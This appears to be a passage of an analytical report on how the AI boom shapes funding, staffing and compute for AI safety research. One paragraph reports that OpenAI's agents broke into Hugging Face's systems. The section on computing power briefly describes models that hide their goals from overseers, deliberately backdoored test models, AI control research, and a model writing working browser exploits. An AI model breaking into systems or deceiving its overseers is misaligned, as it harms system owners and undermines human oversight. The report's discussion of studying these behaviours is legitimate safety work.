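Anthropic's early gifts also don't indicate how much of its giving will fund safety research. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to fellowships at nonprofits, and $50 million to a fund for San Francisco Bay Area charities, whose first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy program. Employees will choose where their own donations go. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, but its followers also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

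The closest thing to a stated split comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which lists "AI resilience" as a priority program alongside life sciences and support for civil society. In June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and planned to invest over $1 billion across its programs within a year. Manifund extrapolates to $250 million for AI safety in 2026, about a quarter of the $1 billion. But resilience also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the resilience money pays for making models safe, and a smaller part pays for alignment.

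How donors divide their gifts among causes affects AI safety funding far more than Anthropic's share price does. Suppose the owners of Anthropic's $144 billion in charitable stock eventually give away 10% of it a year, the rate that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed in a widely read estimate of AI philanthropy. AI safety would gain $144 million a year if it received 1% of those gifts, and $1.44 billion if it received 10%. The larger sum is more than three-quarters of what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. If safety's portion stayed at 1%, the share price would have to rise tenfold to produce that sum.

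Ransohoff's own, broader estimate includes the OpenAI Foundation along with Anthropic's founders and employees, and comes to about $370 billion in assets and $37 billion a year in gifts to all causes. The yearly figure could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors gave faster. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger gives a number similar to the $37 billion and compares it to four or five Gates Foundations. Berger, who is Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said he had "basically no idea" how much of it his own organization might handle.

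### Delays between a boom and the research it funds

Even money that donors intend for safety takes a long time to reach a researcher. A lockup bars most holders of Anthropic stock from selling for up to 180 days after the public offering. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Shares that reach a donor-advised fund can stay there indefinitely, because the law sets no yearly minimum for payouts. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

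Funders then need staff to decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving has one safety employee for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation has one for every $83 million. By November, the foundation still hadn't published a list of the resilience grants it was finalizing in June. Funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor to lead its AI safety program. It also had not announced winners from two calls for proposals that closed in May, though it had promised decisions by the end of summer.

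Some funders now make grants much faster. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for his institute, which aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant there now needs sign-off from only one person besides the grant investigator. Recipients still have to hire, which can take longer than the grant decision. Coefficient Giving says organizations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

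The shorter the time until transformative AI arrives, the more such delays cost. Suppose a boom raises safety funding, but the money takes L years to affect research. If AI arrives after T years, the extra money works for only T − L of them. For small changes in funding, an alignment program's elasticity over the whole period falls from $e_A$ to about

$$e_A\left(1 - \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

With the earlier guess of 0.2 and a two-year delay, the elasticity is 0.15 if AI arrives in eight years and 0.10 if it arrives in four. If AI arrives within two years, the boom has no effect on alignment research through this route.

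Capabilities research benefits from a boom sooner. Anthropic's lockups restrict its shareholders, but the company can immediately start spending the money it raised in the offering. Some of that spending will also be delayed because, as James notes, firms building AI infrastructure are struggling with energy constraints and rising costs. Safety teams inside the company may also get some of the money immediately, so the lockup delay is mainly a problem for independent research.

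Donors can shorten the delay between an investment boom and the safety research it funds by giving before the new money arrives. In late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a program for detecting biological threats, argued that donations are worth more now if a lot of Anthropic money is coming in 2026, and said this would probably shape his own giving. Coefficient Giving is acting on similar reasoning. The risk is that organizations expand in anticipation of money that never arrives, as some did before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

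### If AI stocks fall

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organizations to help investigate, one of which, Redwood Research, depends on philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues from this case that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If AI stocks fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink while the case for checking them gets stronger.

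The argument fits a likely future better than the present. In Manifund's figures for 2026, the only large entry that AI company stock clearly pays for is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, about 13% of the total. If AI stocks halved and the foundation kept giving away the same fraction of its wealth, the field's grants would fall by about 7%. If Anthropic's donors added $1.44 billion a year, as in the example above, AI stock would pay for about half of all grants, and the same crash would cut total grants by 26%.

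These shares can also be used to estimate how much correlation grants produce between A and T. If AI stock pays for 13% of grants, a 1% change in stock prices changes total grants by about 0.13%. Multiplying by 0.2, the guess for how alignment research responds to funding, gives an elasticity of about 0.03. If AI stock pays for half, as in the future case, the elasticity is 0.10. If capabilities spending moves in step with stock prices and the other assumptions from the previous section's example hold, including a standard deviation of a factor of three, grants produce a correlation of only about 0.03 today and 0.10 in the future case. Research inside AI companies probably follows the boom more closely, so a forecast for an in-house program should use a higher number.

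A crash would also slow capabilities research, perhaps more than it slows alignment research. If it permanently halved spending on both fields, with elasticities of 0.5 for capabilities and 0.2 for alignment, the median time to transformative AI would rise from 8 years to 11.3, and the alignment program's median would rise from 12 years to 13.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the program's chance of finishing first would rise from 31% to 40%. A fall of only 24% in capabilities spending would offset a halving of safety funding. The calculation probably makes crashes look better than they are, because an organization that suddenly loses half its income may lose whole teams along with their unfinished work. It also omits other uses of safety money, such as investigating accidents with systems already in use.

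The main danger is a fall in stock prices that reduces safety donors' wealth without slowing AI research. Anthropic's stock need not move with the rest of the industry. On November 23, 2026, for example, the Nasdaq index rose by roughly 6% while Anthropic fell by 1.4%. If a competitor with less charitable owners overtook Anthropic, Anthropic's donors would lose much of their wealth while capabilities research continued at full speed. If safety funding halved and capabilities spending stayed the same, the 12-year program's chance of success would drop from 31% to 25%.

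Endowments could reduce the effect of a crash on safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in approved grants is about 0.6% of its wealth at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's value fell by 90%, the foundation would still have almost $17 billion, enough to continue at that pace for more than 16 years. A donor who gives away 10% of their wealth a year would run out sooner. If that wealth halved, the same grants would use up the rest in five years. A crash would not reduce the money a charity has already made by selling stock, and unlike the FTX money, gifts from legitimately earned shares would not have to go back to creditors. Until the lockups end, though, most of Anthropic's charitable wealth is fully exposed to its share price.

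Older fortunes also provide some protection against a crash. Facebook stock funded most of Coefficient Giving's past grants, and multi-year grants promised to groups such as Redwood would presumably continue through a bad year in the market. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, now invests heavily in AI, so its shares could fall in the same crash. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, the couple moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

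### Donors' influence over research

More money from AI companies might speed up only the research that suits them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the fear that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It predicts that the money will favor groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as those that test its models or do alignment research, over groups such as PauseAI that campaign to halt AI development. This can happen without outright corruption, because many independent safety researchers move in the same social circles as Anthropic's staff and share their view of the problem, so both may overlook the same things.

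That bias might be good for alignment funding as a whole. A particular alignment program could still get less money and attention if donors favored approaches that are useful for the models companies sell today. The field's average elasticity would then be too high for that program.

Several organizations have tried to limit financial conflicts of interest with AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Astralis Foundation refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the equity by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants can't raise the value of its holdings. These rules do little about a shared outlook. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder,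 has acknowledged that the field's funding is too concentrated in its hands and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

Some money already goes to work that AI companies may dislike. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round. Most of the money came from the investor Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million. The round equals about 3% of the safety funding Manifund expects for the year.

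Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, sees inherent risks in paying people to hold you to account. He also expects competitive pressures to be hard to resist without industry-wide accountability mechanisms. He would still welcome Anthropic's employees spending their money on making AI safer, because it is the field they know best.

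## How the AI boom supplies and competes for safety researchers

Safety organizations now find it easier to raise money than to hire. The testing nonprofit METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants a team many times larger. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, Barnes said METR can raise the money it needs but is limited by a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving also sees more promising projects across the field than people to work on them.

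An AI boom attracts people to machine learning, where most of what they learn is useful for both capabilities and safety research. This increases the supply of potential safety researchers, but the boom also raises the pay for capabilities work, which draws people away from safety.

The number of safety researchers equals the number of people with the right training multiplied by the share of them who work on safety. An AI boom therefore increases the number of safety researchers only if the pool of trained people grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If the pool grows by 35% and the share falls by 10%, the number of safety researchers rises by 21.5%. If the pool grows by only 5% and the share falls by 10%, the number falls by 5.5%.

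Companies can raise pay within weeks, but training new researchers takes years. A student who chose computer science because of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, would typically graduate in 2027. A boom may therefore draw more people away from safety research in its first few years than it supplies. If transformative AI arrives in those years, the researchers the boom would later have supplied will come too late to help.

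Besides pay, alarm at rapid progress influences s, because it leads some people to change careers. Many more people want to enter the field than manage to. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) reports that applications to MATS, a fellowship he co-leads that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, have grown about 1.8-fold a year, while the research talent MATS puts to work has grown only 1.25-fold a year.

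### Counting safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed count of the field. McAleese listed every technical AI safety organization he could find, with its founding date and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). He based each estimate on an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The total for 2025 was 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organizations, compared with his 2022 estimate of about 300. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 gave growth of 21% a year. The count includes work on security and testing as well as alignment, so the number of alignment researchers is smaller.

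Readers doubted McAleese's figures for AI companies, which were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese had included only teams that work full-time on technical safety, and he agreed that he might have missed people.

A March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave a much higher count. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, over 13 times McAleese's number for the company. Hiring in the intervening months can't explain most of that gap, so Olson was probably using a broader definition of safety work. If her total replaced McAleese's 85 for the first three companies,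 his count would rise from 604 to about 890.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's new list had also raised the figures for past years. The reader argued that if each update finds people who had been in the field for years, the 2025 count may also be 50–100% too low. McAleese partly agreed, since the new list covered more organizations, but he had also changed his method.

The 2025 analysis assumes that every organization has always had its current number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since 2010. Its 21% growth rate therefore reflects only new organizations. Because existing organizations have also hired, the early totals are too high and the growth rate is probably too low. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years would be 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from organizations missing from the earlier list.

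It is also unclear whether growth is still exponential. One reader thought the curve was starting to flatten in 2025. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before the year's last new organizations could appear. If the field had kept growing at 21% a year, it would have reached about 730 people by September 2026. METR has grown more slowly, from McAleese's estimate of 31 in 2025 to 35 in August 2026, despite the salaries it offers.

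### Growth at the AI companies

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 near the end of that year. By March 2026, OpenAI had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Its staff has thus roughly doubled every year. Anthropic grew even faster in 2023, from 85 people to 300.

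Many of these employees don't do research. OpenAI's planned hires include salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its products, and Epoch AI found that the rise in job openings at AI companies was concentrated in technical roles that help customers in this way. Total headcount is therefore a poor measure of how fast capabilities research is growing.

Even when counting only researchers, adding up each company's hires would make the field appear to grow much faster than it does, because new hires often come from other companies. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese analysis of AI pay, cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the total number of capabilities researchers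 grows by 30–40% a year.

If that is right, and the number of safety researchers grows 21% a year, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher rises by about 12% a year and doubles in roughly six years. The number of safety researchers is still growing because the talent pool is growing faster than safety's share of it is shrinking.

### A rough elasticity

Dividing the logarithms of two growth factors gives an elasticity, provided that one trend is driving the other. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which makes chip sales a convenient measure of the boom. For safety researchers the result is

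$$\frac{\ln 1.21}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.2$$

The same calculation for other groups, and for money, shows how unevenly the field has grown.

| What grew | Yearly growth | Elasticity with respect to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, in McAleese's count | 1.21-fold | 0.2 |
| Research talent put to work by MATS | 1.25-fold | 0.2 |
| Capabilities researchers, by a reader's estimate | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 0.3 to 0.4 |
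| Applications to MATS fellowships | 1.8-fold | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's total staff, late 2023 to March 2026 | about 2.1-fold | 0.8 |
| Grants for AI safety, 2025 to 2026 | about 3.2-fold | 1.3 |

The first row matches the guess of 0.2 that earlier sections used for how alignment research responds to a boom, but the match is weak support. McAleese's 21% is an average over 15 years, most of them before the boom, while the chip figure covers less than three. With the 2023 growth in chip sales, which was roughly sixfold, the calculation would have given 0.1. New safety organizations might also have appeared at about the same rate if chip sales had been flat.

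Headcount also differs from research speed. If speed rises with the number of researchers at an elasticity of 0.75, the figure used earlier for technological progress in general, 0.2 becomes about 0.15.

The gap between growth in grants and growth in the number of researchers is harder to dismiss. If grants tripled while the number of researchers rose by about a fifth, grant money per researcher rose roughly 2.5-fold. Some of the extra money will pay for computing power or for work in later years, but some will raise salaries without adding many people. For example, if safety groups raise pay by 50% and attract 10% more researchers, their wage bill rises by 65%. The elasticity of headcount with respect to wage spending is then ln 1.10 / ln 1.65, or about 0.2.

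### Competing on pay

According to reports in July 2025, Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the reported sums were real and cheap relative to the value such people create. A Meta spokesperson denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of compensation. Even a small fraction of $100 million would exceed METR's top salary.

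Pay also differs between companies and nonprofits at the start of a career. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that Anthropic pays fellows in its four-month research program that amount. This is almost $17,000 a month, while MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel for its autumn 2026 fellowship. Both programs train safety researchers, so a company can outbid a nonprofit even for people who have already chosen to work on safety.

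Funders are trying to narrow the pay gap. Coefficient Giving encourages the organizations it supports to ask for bigger budgets, partly so they can pay enough to compete for talent. This can speed up safety research by drawing people from capabilities work, but recruits from other safety groups don't add to the total and leave those groups short of staff.

宁明亮Seerning argues that the highest salaries depend more on what a company would lose if a rival hired the same person than on what that person produces. Companies can sustain such pay only while they have cash to spare. The four largest cloud computing companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and chips in 2026, and their research salaries come from the same cash flow. If they had to cut back, salaries would fall too, and safety groups could hire researchers for less.

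This would soften the effect of a crash on safety research. In the future case from the previous section, where AI stock pays for about half of all safety grants, halving the stock's value cut total grants by 26%. If salaries also fell by 26%, the remaining grants would support as many researchers as before. But salaries seldom fall that quickly for people who already have jobs, so groups would probably shrink first and benefit later from lower salaries when they hire.

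### Moving between safety and capabilities

Researchers who move from a nonprofit to an AI company may still work on safety. Anthropic says that more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers. Those who accept may continue the same research with better access to models and computing power, but the nonprofit or university that would otherwise have hired them loses a possible mentor or research lead.

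Company programs can also move people towards capabilities research. Anthropic is recruiting fellows for reinforcement learning and machine learning system performance, as well as safety and security, for the cohort starting in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can improve the model's skills and behavior. An applicant interested in safety might end up working on either safety or capabilities.

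Most MATS graduates appear to stay in safety. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded safety startups that are still active. It doesn't say how many of the other 20% went into capabilities. If the figures come from its alumni survey, they may be too high, since MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni are more likely to respond.

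Recruiting for AI safety has sometimes led people to work on capabilities instead. In the online discussion of Kidd's essay, a person who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 described their most obvious effect on a participant. The participant had seemed uninterested in AI safety and left the workshop intending to work on it, but within months had quit their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

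People also leave AI companies to work on safety elsewhere. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start METR. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new safety groups. Former employees bring years of experience, so hiring them avoids some of the delay in training newcomers. A boom may also make leaving easier, because employees who have sold valuable shares can afford lower salaries.

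Governments have had less success keeping staff. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in the interview with Smith that the AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and other countries have struggled to retain people. These departures could slow the field noticeably, since the UK's AI Security Institute is the largest entry in McAleese's technical count, with 50 people. Berger expects some of the experts philanthropy now supports to work for regulators later.

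Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, along with expertise that society needs to govern AI. University groups account for roughly a fifth of McAleese's count. When a professor leaves for a company, the company's safety research may speed up immediately, but the university trains fewer future researchers.

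### Too few mentors

Plenty of people want to enter AI safety research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and 126 (5.7%) received offers. An initial screen and a scoring round reduced the group to 804, whose applications went to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 as candidates they might take, and the 63 of these who did not receive offers went on a waiting list.

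MATS has also begun running three programs a year. If each had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half the number of technical safety staff McAleese counted. The field could then grow much faster than 21% a year if its organizations could employ these trainees.

Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what holds organizations back. A major obstacle was a lack of senior people. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work declines, so even groups with money to spend prefer recruits who can already work independently. This leaves beginners with few places to gain that independence. Some larger organizations could have trained more people but had internal limits on hiring.

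A simple model shows why money does little to remove this obstacle quickly. Suppose that each mentor takes on m trainees a year who will themselves become mentors, that this takes d years, and that nobody leaves. Once growth is steady, the number of mentors multiplies each year by a factor x that satisfies

$$x^{\,d-1}(x-1) = m$$

If each mentor takes on one such trainee every two years and training lasts four years, x is about 1.25, which means growth of 25% a year. Doubling the number of trainees would raise growth to 38%, and halving the training time would raise it to 37%. These inputs are invented, but with other plausible values, too, a funder who doubles training capacity gets much less than double the growth and waits years for the first extra mentors.

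Applications to mentor at MATS have grown 2.2-fold a year, and the share it accepts fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for its winter 2026 program. Plenty of people are willing to mentor, so the shortage is of mentors whom MATS considers good enough or has room for. One critic in the discussion of Kidd's essay thought MATS favored mentors who work on easy but useless problems.

Faster growth could also lower the average quality of researchers, in which case headcounts would overstate the gain in research speed. Kidd said that MATS fellows' technical ability had consistently improved. A longtime observer replied that the typical fellow had become worse with each recent cohort, and that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programs guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the fourth had more very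 weak participants.

Mentors' ratings don't show a clear trend. MATS found that average scores stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Ratings may miss a gradual change, because mentors may compare fellows with one another rather than with past fellows. They may also be a poor measure of whether a fellow understands why AI might be dangerous, which was part of the observer's complaint.

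### Fewer computer science students

For most of the past decade, the technology industry and computer science enrollment grew together. That pattern has ended in the US. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that computer science enrollment has recently fallen sharply at public and private colleges of all sizes, after years of rapid growth. Undergraduate enrollment across all subjects rose 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), so the decline isn't part of a general fall in college attendance.

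Computer science enrollment has dropped suddenly at some colleges. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later, according to university data cited by MarketWatch. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class.

The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links recent enrollment trends partly to the uncertainty AI has created in technology fields. If this is why students are avoiding computer science, progress in AI is now shrinking the pool of future researchers that the boom had been enlarging. Other causes probably contribute, especially at graduate level, where the article reports a sharp fall in master's students. It also cites the cost of study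 and limits on federal loans for graduate students.

The effect may not reach safety research for some time. Students who would have started a four-year degree in fall 2026 would have graduated in 2030, close to the median Metaculus forecast for general AI. Missing graduate students matter sooner, because a master's degree usually takes one or two years. But even if MATS lost a quarter of its applicants, it would still have about 1,650, or 13 for each place. Until there are more mentors and jobs for beginners, having fewer applicants would mostly reduce the number of people turned away.

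On longer timelines, the decline in enrollment could slow both alignment and capabilities research, and companies could attract more of the remaining graduates with higher pay. The effect depends on which students are not enrolling. If most of them wanted a secure programming job rather than a research career, the supply of researchers will fall less than total enrollment.

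## Computing power and models to experiment on

Newly hired safety researchers need chips to run experiments on and models worth studying. Theorists can do without most of this, but much alignment research is now experimental, and it relies on the same kinds of chips and models as capabilities research.

### What the experiments involve

Researchers can check whether a safety test works by building a model with a known flaw. They train an existing model further until it pursues a hidden goal or misbehaves on a certain cue, then see whether colleagues who don't know about the flaw can find it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, run it on large amounts of text, record its internal activity, and may train a second network to sort that activity into recognizable concepts. Evaluators give a model the same tasks many times. Two training runs with the same recipe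 can produce models that behave differently, so researchers may have to repeat a run several times to show that a training method makes models safer.

Rare failures take the most attempts to find. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

A recent security test gives an idea of the cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 used the fixes to find the flaws and wrote working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. If each attempt to catch a rare failure cost as much as one of these attacks, 3,000 attempts would cost about $3 million.

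### Cheaper experiments and new things to study

Progress in AI makes any given experiment cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the $3 million search would cost about $330,000 a year later and less than $40,000 the year after. Better chips and software are a common cause because they lower these costs and also speed up capabilities research.

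Experiments at the scale of the newest models don't get cheaper in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A safety experiment that uses 1% as much computing power as a frontier training run therefore needs about five times more each year. Safety grants grew about 3.2-fold from 2025 to 2026. A grant-funded team whose budget grew at that rate could keep up only if the price of computing power fell by more than a third.

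Capabilities research also creates what safety researchers study. Epoch AI's test would have found nothing if no model could write a browser attack. Similarly, a model can't deceive its overseers about its goals until it can recognize their checks and plan around them. Researchers can train a weaker model to imitate such deception, but they can't be sure that the imitation resembles what a stronger model would do unprompted. Capabilities research affects safety research directly by supplying new models, since extra chips help here only after someone has used them to build a stronger model.

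Capabilities researchers can change an existing system, measure whether it improved and build on the result. Alignment researchers who worry about future systems are at a disadvantage because they have to wait for some of their evidence until those systems exist. They may still lack it after a dangerous model appears, since a model that hides its goals would also try to avoid detection.

Some safety researchers think the disadvantage is smaller than it looks. One argued in an online discussion that much of the work doesn't need a model that is really scheming against its developers. Interpretability researchers can learn a lot from harmless models, and researchers in AI control, who look for ways to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, can use models they have told or trained to be malicious. The same researcher expected the wait to matter much less once AI systems can do most alignment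 research, because the systems worth studying will then be close at hand.

For a program that does have to wait, a faster AI industry brings the model sooner but leaves less time to study it. Let f be the fraction of the time until transformative AI that passes before a suitable model exists, and R the years of work still to do after that. The program finishes first only if

$$(1 - f)\,T > R$$

Suppose a suitable model appears three-quarters of the way to transformative AI. If transformative AI takes eight years, the model appears after six and leaves researchers two years to use it. If a boom cuts the total to four years, researchers get the model three years sooner but have only one year to use it. The boom would have to double the speed of their research just to leave their chances unchanged.

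### Growth in chips and in capacity to run agents

At the 2.5-fold yearly growth used in the previous section, the computing power of AI chips sold doubles roughly every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs that this growth has slowed since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. By July 2026, Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them. There is no such lull for Google's chips. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google's designs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

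Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. One reason for such a gap is that, to produce each new word or word fragment, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the total memory speed of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic speed 3.4-fold. Faster memory probably helps safety researchers who run agents in tests more than it helps those who train models.

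The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later, a 17-fold increase, or about fourfold a year. The world's total grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, to 17.1 million, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

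Capabilities research clearly benefits from this growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

$$(\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}$$

Research needs people to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. In the model proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, quadrupling computing power with the same staff makes progress almost 1.9 times as fast. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.45, close to the 0.5 that Gan assumed for capabilities research. Greenblatt believes that growth in computing power has contributed more to recent algorithmic progress than growth in staff. AI companies have added chips faster than people, and extra people are harder to use in parallel than extra chips.

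### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than humans. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI gave it far less in the regular computing budget, which the company revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

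Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

The promise was vague, and the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% at first with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year. OpenAI later said it was keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the company. Critics answered that the announcement had tied the promise to the new team.

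Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the boom would have made it less important over time, because the promise covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 was about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of what the company used two years later. The promised amount would have been larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received, but it still would not have grown with later orders.

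Office politics may also have affected the team's access to chips. Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said getting computing power became harder afterwards. Sources also said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for more. But another source said the team had struggled to get chips from the start.

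### Safety's share at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the disclosure, Anthropic cautioned that this share doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

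Even a small share of a very large budget can give safety research a lot of computing power. OpenAI divided its chips about equally between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic does the same, its safety work gets about 3% of the company's total. That share would be about $300 million of its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, or $1.2 billion a year. Manifund expects all the safety funders it lists to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The same 3% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, well over a fifth of everything OpenAI had two years earlier.

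But the 6% covers a single week at one company, so it can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, mainly to verify an agreement to slow AI development. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without such an agreement and 20% with one. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the totals would be accurate enough to confirm that cut, but too coarse to track a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

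### Chips for outside researchers

University and nonprofit researchers usually have to rent chips or get them from a donor. For most of them the obstacle is price, since the biggest AI companies don't use all the available chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

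Some funders now help with computing power, as Nvidia is doing in Britain. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to ask for larger computing budgets.

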